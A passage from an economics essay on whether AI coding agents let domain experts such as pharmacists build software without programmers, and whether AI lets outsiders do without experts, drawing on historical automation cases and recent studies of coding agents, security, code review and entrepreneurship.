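Programmers have heard for seventy years that experts would soon do without them. In the early 1950s, programmers had to spell out a calculation almost step by step for the machine. IBM predicted in 1954 that its programming language FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Released in 1957, FORTRAN let scientists write formulas much as they would on paper, and a compiler translated them into machine instructions. COBOL followed in 1960 with commands that looked like English, partly so that managers could read the programs. Spreadsheets arrived in 1979 and let accountants build financial models themselves. In the early 1980s, the consultant James Martin wrote a book about developing applications without programmers.

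These predictions were partly right. Many physicists wrote their own FORTRAN, and millions of people who don't consider themselves programmers have written spreadsheet formulas. But the number of programmers in the United States rose from 443,000 in 1983 to 613,000 in 1998, and the number of systems analysts and computer scientists rose from 276,000 to 1.47 million.

One reason is that demand for software grew so much. When programming gets cheaper, people order programs they could not have afforded before. Similarly, Bessen reports that machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, but the number of weavers rose because people bought so much more of the cheaper cloth. One weaver could then do the work of fifty, so sales had to grow more than fiftyfold to create new jobs. Demand for letters and drawings also grew as they became cheaper, but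 the people who wanted them could increasingly make them themselves.

The new tools also handled only the easier part of many programs. A pharmacist with a spreadsheet can compare one patient's potassium reading with 3.4. The system at LDS Hospital had to make that comparison for every patient, using another department's records. Each program an expert writes is one more to connect to the others. If a hospital goes from five programs to ten, the number of possible connections between them rises from 10 to 45.

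Software also needs maintenance. A letter is finished when someone posts it, but a hospital must keep changing its alert system as new drugs come out and the laboratory replaces its computers. Suppose the hospital's only programmer writes one system a year, and each system then takes up a tenth of a programmer's time every year. After ten years, maintenance alone is a full-time job. If a new tool doubles the speed of writing but does nothing for maintenance, and the hospital orders twice as many systems, maintenance becomes a full-time job after five years. Writing software faster therefore created more work for programmers, as long as somebody had to maintain it. Naur's two groups of compiler programmers showed how hard maintenance is for people who did not write the original program.

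However, the occupation did not grow evenly. In 1983 there were 1.6 programmers for every systems analyst or computer scientist, but by 1998 there were 2.4 analysts and scientists for every programmer. Analysts work out what a system should do and how its parts should fit together, so the growth was greatest in jobs that combined knowledge of software with deciding what to build. Some of that growth may be due to new job titles for much the same work. People with the title "programmer" are a much weaker counter-example to typists on their own, because the number of programmers grew by 38%, against 30% for all jobs.

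### What separates the cases

A manager could learn to type well enough in a few weeks, and a designer could learn page layout in a few months. An engineer could make simple CAD drawings with some practice, but complicated ones could still take a drafter's experience. Building a large program took years of training, even with FORTRAN. Implementers lost work when a tool made it easy for experts to learn, and benefited when the tool stayed hard to use. For example, the typewriter created typing jobs that the word processor later eliminated.

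How much the two people had to discuss also mattered. Designers gained so much from desktop publishing because they changed each page many times and had needed to explain each change to a typesetter. Managers who revised letters had the same problem with typists on a smaller scale. An expert who can describe exactly what she wants and rarely changes her mind has less to gain from doing the work herself.

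Implementers with other skills did better. Secretaries could coordinate people's work, and architectural drafters knew how to put a building together. Typists, who did little but type, had the steepest decline. This fits Garicano and colleagues' idea of weak and strong bundles, although even with a strong bundle, the number of secretaries fell by a quarter in fifteen years.

Bessen reports that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people no longer wanted the service or because a new technology made it obsolete, as happened to telegraph operators. He concludes that automation is nearly always partial, and that partial automation need not reduce employment. But an occupation can stay in the census after losing most of its jobs. The number of typists, for example, has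 fallen by more than 80% since 2000.

As far as the evidence goes, experts did not get much of a raise in any of these cases. Managers, engineers and designers got the new tool at about the same time as their competitors. But some could work faster and had more control over the result, and firms created more jobs for them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A pharmacist with a coding agent is in a similar position to a designer in 1986. She can try a rule, see which patients it flags and change it the same afternoon, instead of writing to a programmer and waiting. If the history of typesetting is a guide, revising the rule quickly may matter more to her than saving the programmer's fee.

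But she does not have to learn programming in the way that managers had to learn to type. Someone had to operate word processors and CAD step by step, and FORTRAN still required an exact formula, whereas a coding agent takes instructions in ordinary language. The difficulty of learning to program therefore protects programmers much less than it did against earlier tools. Coding agents can also read and change old programs. If they become good enough at maintenance, cheaper software will create less maintenance work for people than it used to.

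Growing demand may not protect programmers either. It helped them in the past because anyone who wanted more software had to hire more programmers. If a hospital pharmacist can build software with an agent, the hospital may build ten times as many systems without hiring another programmer, just as firms produced many more documents without hiring more typists.

These histories also cover only half of the subject, the automation of implementation skill. Typists could not use a word processor to work out what a letter should say, and drafters could not use a 1980s CAD program to work out how thick a beam had to be, so managers and engineers could adopt these tools without worrying that their typists and drafters would replace them. An AI system that can answer questions about drug interactions may help a programmer do without a pharmacist, and the histories of typists and typesetters don't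 show how that will turn out.

Speed may be the most important difference. Manthorpe emphasises that computers changed office work much more slowly than people expected, and that many secretaries found other jobs during the 1990s boom. Office support's share of American employment fell by about 1.5% a year between 1980 and 2022. If people work for forty years, about 2.5% of an occupation retires each year, so employers could in principle have achieved the whole reduction by not replacing everyone who left. The number of typists has fallen by about 7% a year since 2000, which is too fast for retirement alone to account for. Programmers would face the same problem if coding agents reduced the need for them that quickly, and many are decades from retirement.

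## Can domain experts now build software without programmers?

Coding agents could reduce the need for programmers, as word processors did for typists, but only if people who aren't programmers can use them. So far, people with no software training seem able to build small programs for their own use. They are much worse at judging whether a program is safe or correct, and there is little evidence that they can keep a large one running for years.

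*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary school teacher with no software background who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, had Google's AI Studio write the program, then tested it and corrected the bugs. People often call this vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and judging it by how it runs, without reading the code. The tool made significant mistakes, but she completed the app. She was not a typical teacher, though. She was an enthusiast who had just taken a course in Google's AI tools and built more than 20 things with them.

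*Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) reports early promise, with important caveats, among clinicians with little or no coding experience who built health apps. Cases like these show that some domain experts can build software without programmers, but not how many try and give up.

### What 235,000 people did with a coding agent

Anthropic analysed a much larger dataset of about 400,000 sessions in which roughly 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read and classified each transcript, and no researcher read them.

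The model rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. It inferred the user's occupation from files, documents and vocabulary, with instructions not to treat coding as a sign of a software job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

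To measure success, the model first judged whether users had done what they set out to do. A "verified" success also needed at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation.

Users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution decisions to Claude. Most sessions at least partly succeeded, but there was hard evidence of full success in far fewer.

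| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions, novice users | 15% | 77% |
| All sessions, intermediate to expert users | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Sessions producing code, software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Sessions producing code, other occupations | 29% | 88% |

The first two rows compare sessions of the same kind, in the same month and at a similar estimated value. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Both software and other occupations improved over the seven months, and the five-point gap between them stayed the same.

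Expertise also mattered when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The real difference may be larger, because experts got stuck on tasks that were worth about twice as much and were probably harder.

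Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A novice's instruction typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that difference came from the tasks experts worked on. Among comparable sessions, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% more actions and 13% more output, which compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output from the bottom of the scale to the top.

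### Whose expertise?

Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits from the conclusion that people in any field can use it. It also acknowledges that it can't see what happened to the code after the session. If a pharmacist tries her new alert on ten patients and tells Claude it works, the session counts as a verified success, even if the alert later misses every patient whose potassium result came from an outside laboratory.

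The measure may also treat occupations differently. Programmers routinely run tests and save their changes in a way the model can recognise. Other people may succeed without leaving that evidence, which would make them look less successful than they are. But people who can't read code may also confirm results that a programmer would reject, which would make them look more successful than they are. The study can't show which error is larger.

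Users also chose their own tasks. If software engineers bring harder problems than accountants do, similar success rates don't mean similar ability. An accountant who uses a coding agent also probably knows more about computers than most accountants.

The biggest difficulty is how Anthropic measures expertise. It concludes that domain knowledge matters more than the ability to write code, but its ratings measure command of the task, which for many tasks includes technical knowledge. Its sample conversation for the expert level shows deep knowledge of a particular program and its technical environment. Many of these experts may therefore resemble Naur's group A, who knew their own compiler thoroughly. The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcript. Corrections from Claude count as a sign that the user is a novice, and Claude has little reason to make them when a session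 goes smoothly.

The jump from 15% to at least 28% therefore shows that understanding what you are doing helps, but not that knowing pharmacy makes up for not knowing software. The comparison between occupations is better evidence for the second claim, with the reservations above.

The most successful group succeeds 18 percentage points more often than novices, and at least 13 of those points come from reaching the intermediate level. This weakens the claim that the deepest experts gain most from coding agents. If a pharmacist with three years' experience can direct an agent nearly as well as one with thirty, many pharmacists can do it, and none of them can charge more for a skill that common. Deep experts might still be better at choosing what to build, which is where Agrawal and colleagues expect the largest gains. Success rates don't measure this, because a session can count as a success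 even if the software wasn't worth building.

### Experiments with people outside their field

An experiment can avoid the problem of self-chosen work by giving everyone the same task. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested 487 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group in the spring of 2024. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics. A random half got ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and training in how to use it. The others learned to use Google and the websites that data scientists rely on.

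Each consultant got two of three data science tasks and had 90 minutes for each. The designers made sure that ChatGPT would get the tasks wrong on its own. For comparison, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI. The table shows how far the consultants fell short of the data scientists, in percentage points.

| Task | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to clean and combine data | 14 | 63 |
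| Understanding statistics | 12 | 32 |
| Building a predictive model | 26 | 43 |

On the coding task, the consultants with ChatGPT were statistically indistinguishable from the data scientists. Still, only five of the 167 who submitted it got everything right.

Afterwards, all the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. Those who had used it did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. The ChatGPT users had also become more overconfident about the tool, putting the chance that it could solve problems beyond its ability 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

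The consultants learned nothing, but that may not matter much for bargaining. A pharmacist who can build the system only with an agent has as good an outside option as one who can build it alone, as long as she can count on having the agent. But the experiment doesn't show that a consultant can replace a data scientist, because the data scientists had to work without AI. A firm choosing between them today would give the tool to both. GPT-4 was also far weaker than current agents, so the shortfalls in the table are probably out of date.

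Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, studied which skills help when nobody sees the code. They had 100 students recreate sample applications by instructing an AI agent, then scored the results. The scores had a correlation of 0.39 with computer science achievement and 0.29 with writing skill. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that each could account for on its own, about 15% and 8%. Computer science achievement still predicted scores after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability.

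This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a coding background matters little. However, the students worked from samples that someone else had designed, so they couldn't benefit from knowing a field the way a pharmacist building her own alert system can. Timing may also matter. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports productivity gains from AI only among experienced programmers, but its data run only to the end of 2024.

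Bennett et al. (2026) have registered a more direct test in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They measure coding knowledge separately from five other components of expertise, including career experience and skill with AI. They also have the AI models attempt every task alone, which should show how much the people add.

### Working code that its owner doesn't understand

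Even people who can program understand less of a program when an agent builds it for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, while the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

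Students who knew more about web programming wrote more accurate code when using the chatbot, but with the agent, beginners' code was as accurate as experienced students'. However, agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own programs, and beginners understood least. Students who pasted in the task and accepted every edit also tended to understand less.

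All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better, even though they started from better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern with 55 students. Those who used ChatGPT scored 0.89 on a coding assessment, against 0.69 for the rest, but remembered less about their work both immediately afterward and 48 hours later. The memory gap didn't widen over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem never to have learned the material, rather than to have forgotten it faster.

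A pharmacist may not care how her alert system works, but she will when it starts flagging the wrong patients and the agent's first few repairs don't help.

### Firms whose experts learned the tools

Before coding agents existed, some firms were teaching technical skills to people outside their IT departments. *Reskilling the Workforce for AI*, from Wharton Human-AI Research, summarises Prasanna Tambe's study of job advertisements from 2013 to 2016 and workers' career profiles from 2008 to 2021. By 2016, only a third of the advertisements that asked for skill with algorithms were for IT jobs. The rest were for people such as finance managers and healthcare practitioners, who would combine that skill with knowledge of their own field. Firms that invested in AI and had such people were worth more on the stock market.

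Tambe's explanation is that an algorithm's predictions are hard to use without knowing the field, so sending every question to a central team of specialists creates a bottleneck. Domain experts who can use the algorithms themselves avoid that bottleneck, as graphic designers did when they no longer had to wait for a typesetter. The firms may also have been better managed in other ways, which would raise their value too. A higher stock market value goes to shareholders, and if the experts had captured the whole gain in higher pay, the firms would have been worth no more than before.

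### What still takes a programmer

A program can appear to work and still be unsafe. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested scripts that three AI platforms wrote for the kind of request a non-expert would make. Every script had security vulnerabilities, and a non-expert reading the code would not have seen them.

Hiring a programmer does not necessarily make software secure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave 44 professional developers tasks that involved security, some with an AI assistant and some without. Although the developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, none produced a fully secure program, with or without the assistant. A hospital that worries about patient records needs someone with security expertise, which many programmers lack.

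Wrong answers are another problem. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical programs for economists. Agents removed almost all the loud failures, where the program crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, where it runs and returns a wrong value.

Errors that kept a program from running used to stop people who couldn't program, so removing those errors lets many more people finish something. Errors that produce wrong results without warning are harder for a non-programmer to notice, though the pharmacist has an advantage here. She knows that a patient on digitalis with a potassium reading of 2.9 and no supplement must trigger the alert, and a programmer might not. But she may not think to test a patient with two records, or a reading that the laboratory corrected an hour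 later. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 people who vibe code, concludes that the practice has made more people able to create software without making them equally able to evaluate it.

Connecting a program to other systems is also harder than writing it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent in the kind of software companies use to manage orders, stock and accounts. The agent was reliable on simple tasks but failed on complex ones, which required it to translate business rules into code. Joining the pharmacy's records to the laboratory's, as at LDS Hospital, is such a task. Laycock (2026), in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, likewise argues that building an app over a weekend is different from building software for a whole organisation, though she has a commercial interest in that view as chief technology officer of Thoughtworks,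 a consultancy that builds such software.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers avoided pure vibe coding when using agents, and concluded that non-professionals would probably struggle to build complex software that way. That conclusion was limited to 2025, and agents have improved considerably since.

### More code than people can check

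If writing code were the main obstacle to producing software, AI agents should already have led to much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers saved up to 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects, and released 30% more finished versions.

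They explain the drop by how poorly extra code substitutes for the human work that follows it, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. The estimate here is 0.25, which is very low. If code and human work count equally, that elasticity gives

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

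With one unit of each, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to only 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it to no more than 1.26. Doubling both doubles output. (The full model applies this step several times, from lines of code up to releases.)

New apps became more common in most of the app marketplaces that the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces.

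These results are less discouraging for the pharmacist than they look. The data leave out software that organisations build for their own use, such as her alert system, which would never appear in an app store. Her system needs only one customer, and she already knows what that customer wants. Counting releases also understates the gain if each release now contains more improvements than it used to.

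*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it is added. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21 to 44. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%, and that other changes across the company account for the rest of the increase.

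The number of changes grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company dealt with this largely by having AI do the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not undo changes any more often than before. That is mildly reassuring, but developers undo a change only if somebody notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

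Managers had the largest proportional increase in output, about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers at different levels. He and colleagues suggest that managers who had written little code could now contribute more, as one would expect if AI helps the people who decide what to build. But there were only 42 managers, and managers at a software company know a lot about software. Output rose by 44% in code collections started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, if agents help least with old programs, a pharmacist's system will be easiest to build in its first year and harder to change later.

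### Do deciding and delivering resist automation?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, expect the human bottlenecks in software work to last. They divide that work into deciding what to build, executing the decision, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and being accountable for it. AI has greatly reduced the work of executing. They argue that deciding won't shrink in the same way, because once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use AI to make it too, and the advantage moves to decisions that AI can't make yet. Delivering is hard to automate because somebody must be accountable, and the law can require that person to be human however good AI gets. Fortune (2026) reports that Narayanan went further in a July talk and described deciding and delivering as growing.

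Narayanan and Kapoor think the hard part of building software was always making good decisions while remaining accountable, not the programming language. They use this argument mainly to explain why software companies have not replaced their engineers, but they also apply it to domain experts. For example, they bet against some people's expectation that lawyers will create most legal software.

A finding cited to show that writing code was never the bottleneck is weaker evidence than it looks. It puts the share of time developers spend writing code at between 9% and 61%, depending on the study. If the true figure is 9%, instant code would let a developer do only about 10% more work. If it is 61%, the developer could do more than two and a half times as much.

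Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about judgment can also support the opposite conclusion. If the remaining work is deciding which patients need a warning, the pharmacist is better at it than the programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor must also claim that good software takes judgment about software, such as how to store the data, who may see it, and what should happen when the laboratory's system is down. The evidence on security and silent errors supports this claim. However, standard services already make many of these choices for small programs, such as how users log in and where the data are kept, so the pharmacist needs that judgment mainly when the standard choice is wrong for her hospital.

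Delivery is also being partly automated, as the shift to AI review at He and colleagues' company shows. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who think humans must stay involved at every step. The software company StrongDM has told its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Few hospitals would copy that rule for drug alerts, but the person accountable for the alerts doesn't have to be a programmer. The pharmacist is already accountable for the drugs she dispenses, and a hospital could make her accountable for the alerts too.

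Narayanan and Kapoor expect that getting computers to do new things will require a mix of software skills, AI skills and domain expertise, and they leave open whether today's software engineers will do this work. It is also uncertain how far AI itself will learn to plan.

If hospitals insist that a programmer approve every system, programmers could regain some bargaining power. In the earlier example, a pharmacist could net $75,000 with an agent and no programmer. If she can't deliver the system without approval, and only one programmer can give it, her outside option falls to zero and they each get $37,500 under Nash's rule, although the programmer may do only a few days' work. If ten programmers could approve it and each would accept $2,000, she pays a little over $2,000. The approval requirement would keep programmers employed as reviewers, but it would raise their pay only while there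 were too few of them to check everything that pharmacists and agents produce.

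## Can people without domain expertise now do without the expert?

A hospital could also try to leave out the pharmacist. The programmer can ask an AI system what potassium level is dangerous for a patient on digitalis, and he will get a confident answer. He may not need the pharmacist if that answer is right, but he may not be able to tell whether it is.

### Taxi drivers and satellite navigation

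London's taxi drivers faced this kind of competition long before chatbots. To get a licence, they must still pass a test called the Knowledge (Transport for London, *Taxi and private hire action plan 2025*, 2025), and most candidates spend years memorising the city's streets for it. Satellite navigation gave every other driver a usable route for almost nothing. Those drivers still had to know how to drive, but far more people can do that than know London's streets. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise*, calls what the taxi drivers had learned "stranded expertise".

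Most of the newcomers drive private hire cars, which passengers have to book, often through an app such as Uber. According to the trade publication TaxiPoint, London had just under 60,000 private hire drivers in 2009/10 and 111,263 in July 2026 (*HUGE RISE*, 2026). The city had only 16,290 licensed taxi drivers in October 2025, according to DM News' *London taxi driver numbers continue to fall* (2025). Six in ten of them are 56 or older, according to TaxiPoint's *THE TRADE IS RETIRING* (2026), and few young people are joining.

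The taxi drivers who remain still seem to earn more than their new private hire competitors. Among drivers who disclosed their income in a survey, almost three in ten taxi drivers lived in households with at least £47,850 a year, compared with fewer than one in ten private hire drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Knowledge pays off as taxi drivers outpace private hire in household earnings*. The comparison is rough because household income includes a partner's pay. Taxi drivers also have a legal advantage, since only they may pick up passengers who hail them in the street, as National Geographic explains. The Knowledge may now be worth more for the licence it leads to than for helping drivers navigate.

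The American figures are clearer. In Autor and Thompson's data, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew about two and a half times between 2000 and 2018, while employment in other occupations grew by 5%. Drivers' real hourly pay rose by about 4%, compared with 6% in other occupations. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation had brought "lower wages, but many more drivers", but on these figures drivers' average pay fell only relative to other jobs.

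Drivers who already had jobs may have done worse than the average. Frey, Berger and Chen compared American cities with and without Uber. The Oxford Martin School (2017) reports that the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50% after Uber arrived and that salaried drivers' pay fell by about 10%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of navigation. Uber also found passengers for its drivers, let them choose their hours and got around limits on the number of taxis in many cities. A driver with satellite navigation but not the Uber app would have had trouble finding customers. Similarly, a programmer who relies on AI for pharmacology may have trouble selling an alert system to hospitals that trust only pharmacists.

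### Replacing one expert with another

When expertise becomes easier to obtain, this can also change which experts a team wants. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, a study of the Kinect sensor, Teodoridis found that research teams dropped the specialists whose skill had become easier to obtain and began to include specialists from other fields, whom they reached through generalists.

If AI can supply the standard drug interactions, a hospital's programmer may no longer need a pharmacist for them. The hospital could then spend the pharmacist's fee on a different domain expert, such as a kidney specialist who knows which patients the standard rules don't fit.

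### How much AI helps beginners

The best-known experiments on AI at work used models that are now obsolete. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that predated ChatGPT. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners and less skilled agents resolved 30–34% more, while the most experienced hardly improved (summarised in Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*). If a beginner used to solve two problems an hour and an experienced agent three, a gain of that size would close about two thirds of the gap.

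Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern among 758 consultants, with gains of about 43% for those who started in the weaker half and 17% for the rest. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten such studies. Seven, including one on legal work and one on taxi driving, found that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers. AI widened the gap in investment analysis, debating and running a business.

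However, most of these studies compare people already hired for the same job, so even the weaker participants were not outsiders. The studies show that beginners can manage with less help from senior colleagues, but not that outsiders can replace those colleagues.

Cruces and colleagues tested a wider range of people, recruiting 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem and had to work out the cause from several documents and propose a solution. A random half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. People with more education outscored people with less by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant but by only 0.14 with it, so AI closed three quarters of the gap.

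All the participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better. This is more encouraging than the result for the consultants in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, who had learned nothing from ChatGPT. But although heavy use of the assistant was enough for a good score on the task, people did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves.

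Cruces and colleagues deliberately chose a problem that required no specialist knowledge. Their result suggests that AI can make up for much of a difference in general education but can't show whether AI makes up for not having studied pharmacy.

*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) covers researchers who work across two fields, whose position is closer to the programmer's. While 80% felt highly confident in their main field, only 27% did in their second, and they found AI most helpful where they knew least. One participant learned little from it about operations management, her own field, but felt it was teaching her labour economics. She may have been right, but she was less able to notice mistakes in labour economics, so her impression isn't good evidence that the answers were better there.

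### A limit for outsiders

In 2024, the British trading company IG let researchers test whether employees could do the work of another department. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, asked employees to plan and then write an article for the company's website, and gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI tool. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the group sizes: 12 web analysts, who regularly write such articles; 26 marketing specialists, who do not; and 40 technologists, such as software developers and data scientists.

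Harvard Business School Publishing's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the average scores, out of 5.

| | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and marketing specialists wrote almost as well as the analysts. The technologists' articles scored about 3.4 whether or not they used AI.

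*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that some technologists made the AI's drafts worse. They were used to technical documents, so they cut the marketing language, removed the lines that invite readers to act, and made articles too short to do well in search engines. One data scientist admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

AI helped outsiders more with planning than with carrying out the plan, even though implementation is the part that AI is supposed to make easier. The plan was an outline that followed a template, while writing the article required many small decisions about what would appeal to a reader. In this case, much of the domain expertise was in the step that Vendraminelli and colleagues call execution.

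The limit may also be easier to remove than they suggest. If the technologists spoiled good drafts, IG could have told them not to edit the drafts, or built its length rules into the tool. AI also cut the average time for planning and writing across all participants from about 150 minutes to 45, so a company that would accept a slightly worse article might still give the work to a technologist. With only 12 analysts, some of whom worked without AI, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them and the marketing specialists.

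In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers and networks running, also say that AI lets them attempt more advanced tasks but that they still need expertise to finish them. One estimated that AI can complete 60 to 70% of a task and that the rest requires adjustments by an expert. If that is typical, an employer could manage with far fewer hours of expert work but would still need some.

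### Starting a business without experience

Running a business also takes expertise, and AI seems to have led more people to try it without that expertise. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examines the registrations of more than 12.8 million new firms in China. After ChatGPT appeared, more firms started up in places that already had strong AI skills, and small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase. The new firms had less experienced founders, fewer shareholders and smaller management teams. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a similar result from Cao and Bhatia, who found the largest effect on founders who had never managed people or studied business at an advanced level.

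*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) covers more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website for new digital products. People launched more products alone after ChatGPT appeared, but many of these were short-lived experiments, and teams still produced the most successful products. Founders who can now launch alone may therefore still want a partner to help them succeed.

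*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, measured how AI advice affected existing businesses in Kenya. According to Columbia Business School, the trial gave half of 640 business owners a GPT-4-based assistant through WhatsApp and the other half training guides from the International Labour Organization. Their businesses included farms, restaurants and internet cafés.

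On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8%. The latest version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that the high performers may have gained over 15%.

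High and low performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*. Low performers tended to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more. High performers chose ideas that suited their business. One worked out how to keep the power on during blackouts, and another began selling gaming accessories in an internet café.

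A price cut can greatly reduce a shop's profit. Suppose a shop buys shirts for $8 and sells them for $10. If it lowers the price to $9, its profit on each shirt falls by half, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same. An owner who knows her customers may see at once that they won't buy that many.

Poor judgment may not be the only explanation, since an owner with no savings can't buy a generator but can still cut her prices. The trial sorted businesses by past performance, not by what their owners knew. Still, it shows that people can end up worse off when they take expert-sounding advice without an expert to help them choose. David Holtz, one of the researchers, says there is some evidence that human coaches can help with this. An expert who used to sell the whole plan might then sell an hour of advice on which suggestions to follow.

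### Does domain expertise gain value?

In *It was never the keyboard* (2026), World Bank economist Lokshin argues that AI makes domain expertise more valuable. Lokshin points out that each new model is better at working out what people mean, so skill at phrasing requests soon loses its value, while knowledge of the subject continues to matter.

He compares AI to a very knowledgeable colleague. Someone who knows nothing about ancient life on other planets might ask this colleague whether Jupiter has dinosaurs, learn that it doesn't, and not know what to ask next. A planetary scientist would ask how well a telescope can detect methane on distant planets, and each answer would lead to another question.

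But a helpful colleague who says "no" would also explain what researchers in the field do look for, and AI systems can do this too. A participant in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* used AI to find out which concepts existed in a field new to her, and could then search for them herself.

Most experiments find the largest gains among less skilled workers, which is an obvious objection to Lokshin's argument. He answers that these experiments show who benefits today. He expects AI to take over completely the structured tasks where it now helps beginners most, leaving people with the work that requires judgment. Autor and Thompson also think teamwork between people and AI in customer service may be temporary. They compare it to chess, where a person and a computer together could for a while beat either alone.

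The chess example does not help Lokshin's case, though. Those teams became obsolete because computers got so good that experts' judgment added nothing. Domain expertise will gain value only if AI remains worse than experts at judging its own output. Lokshin assumes it will, and calls the ability to judge that output "the input that AI cannot supply".

He also cites the Kenyan trial, saying that struggling owners didn't know enough to ask specific questions. Otis and colleagues found no such difference in the questions owners asked. Their results support his argument about evaluating AI's answers, but not his argument about asking better questions. A 2024 paper on AI and materials scientists also seemed to show rising returns to judgment, but it no longer counts as evidence because MIT disowned it in 2025.

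### Why the experiments disagree

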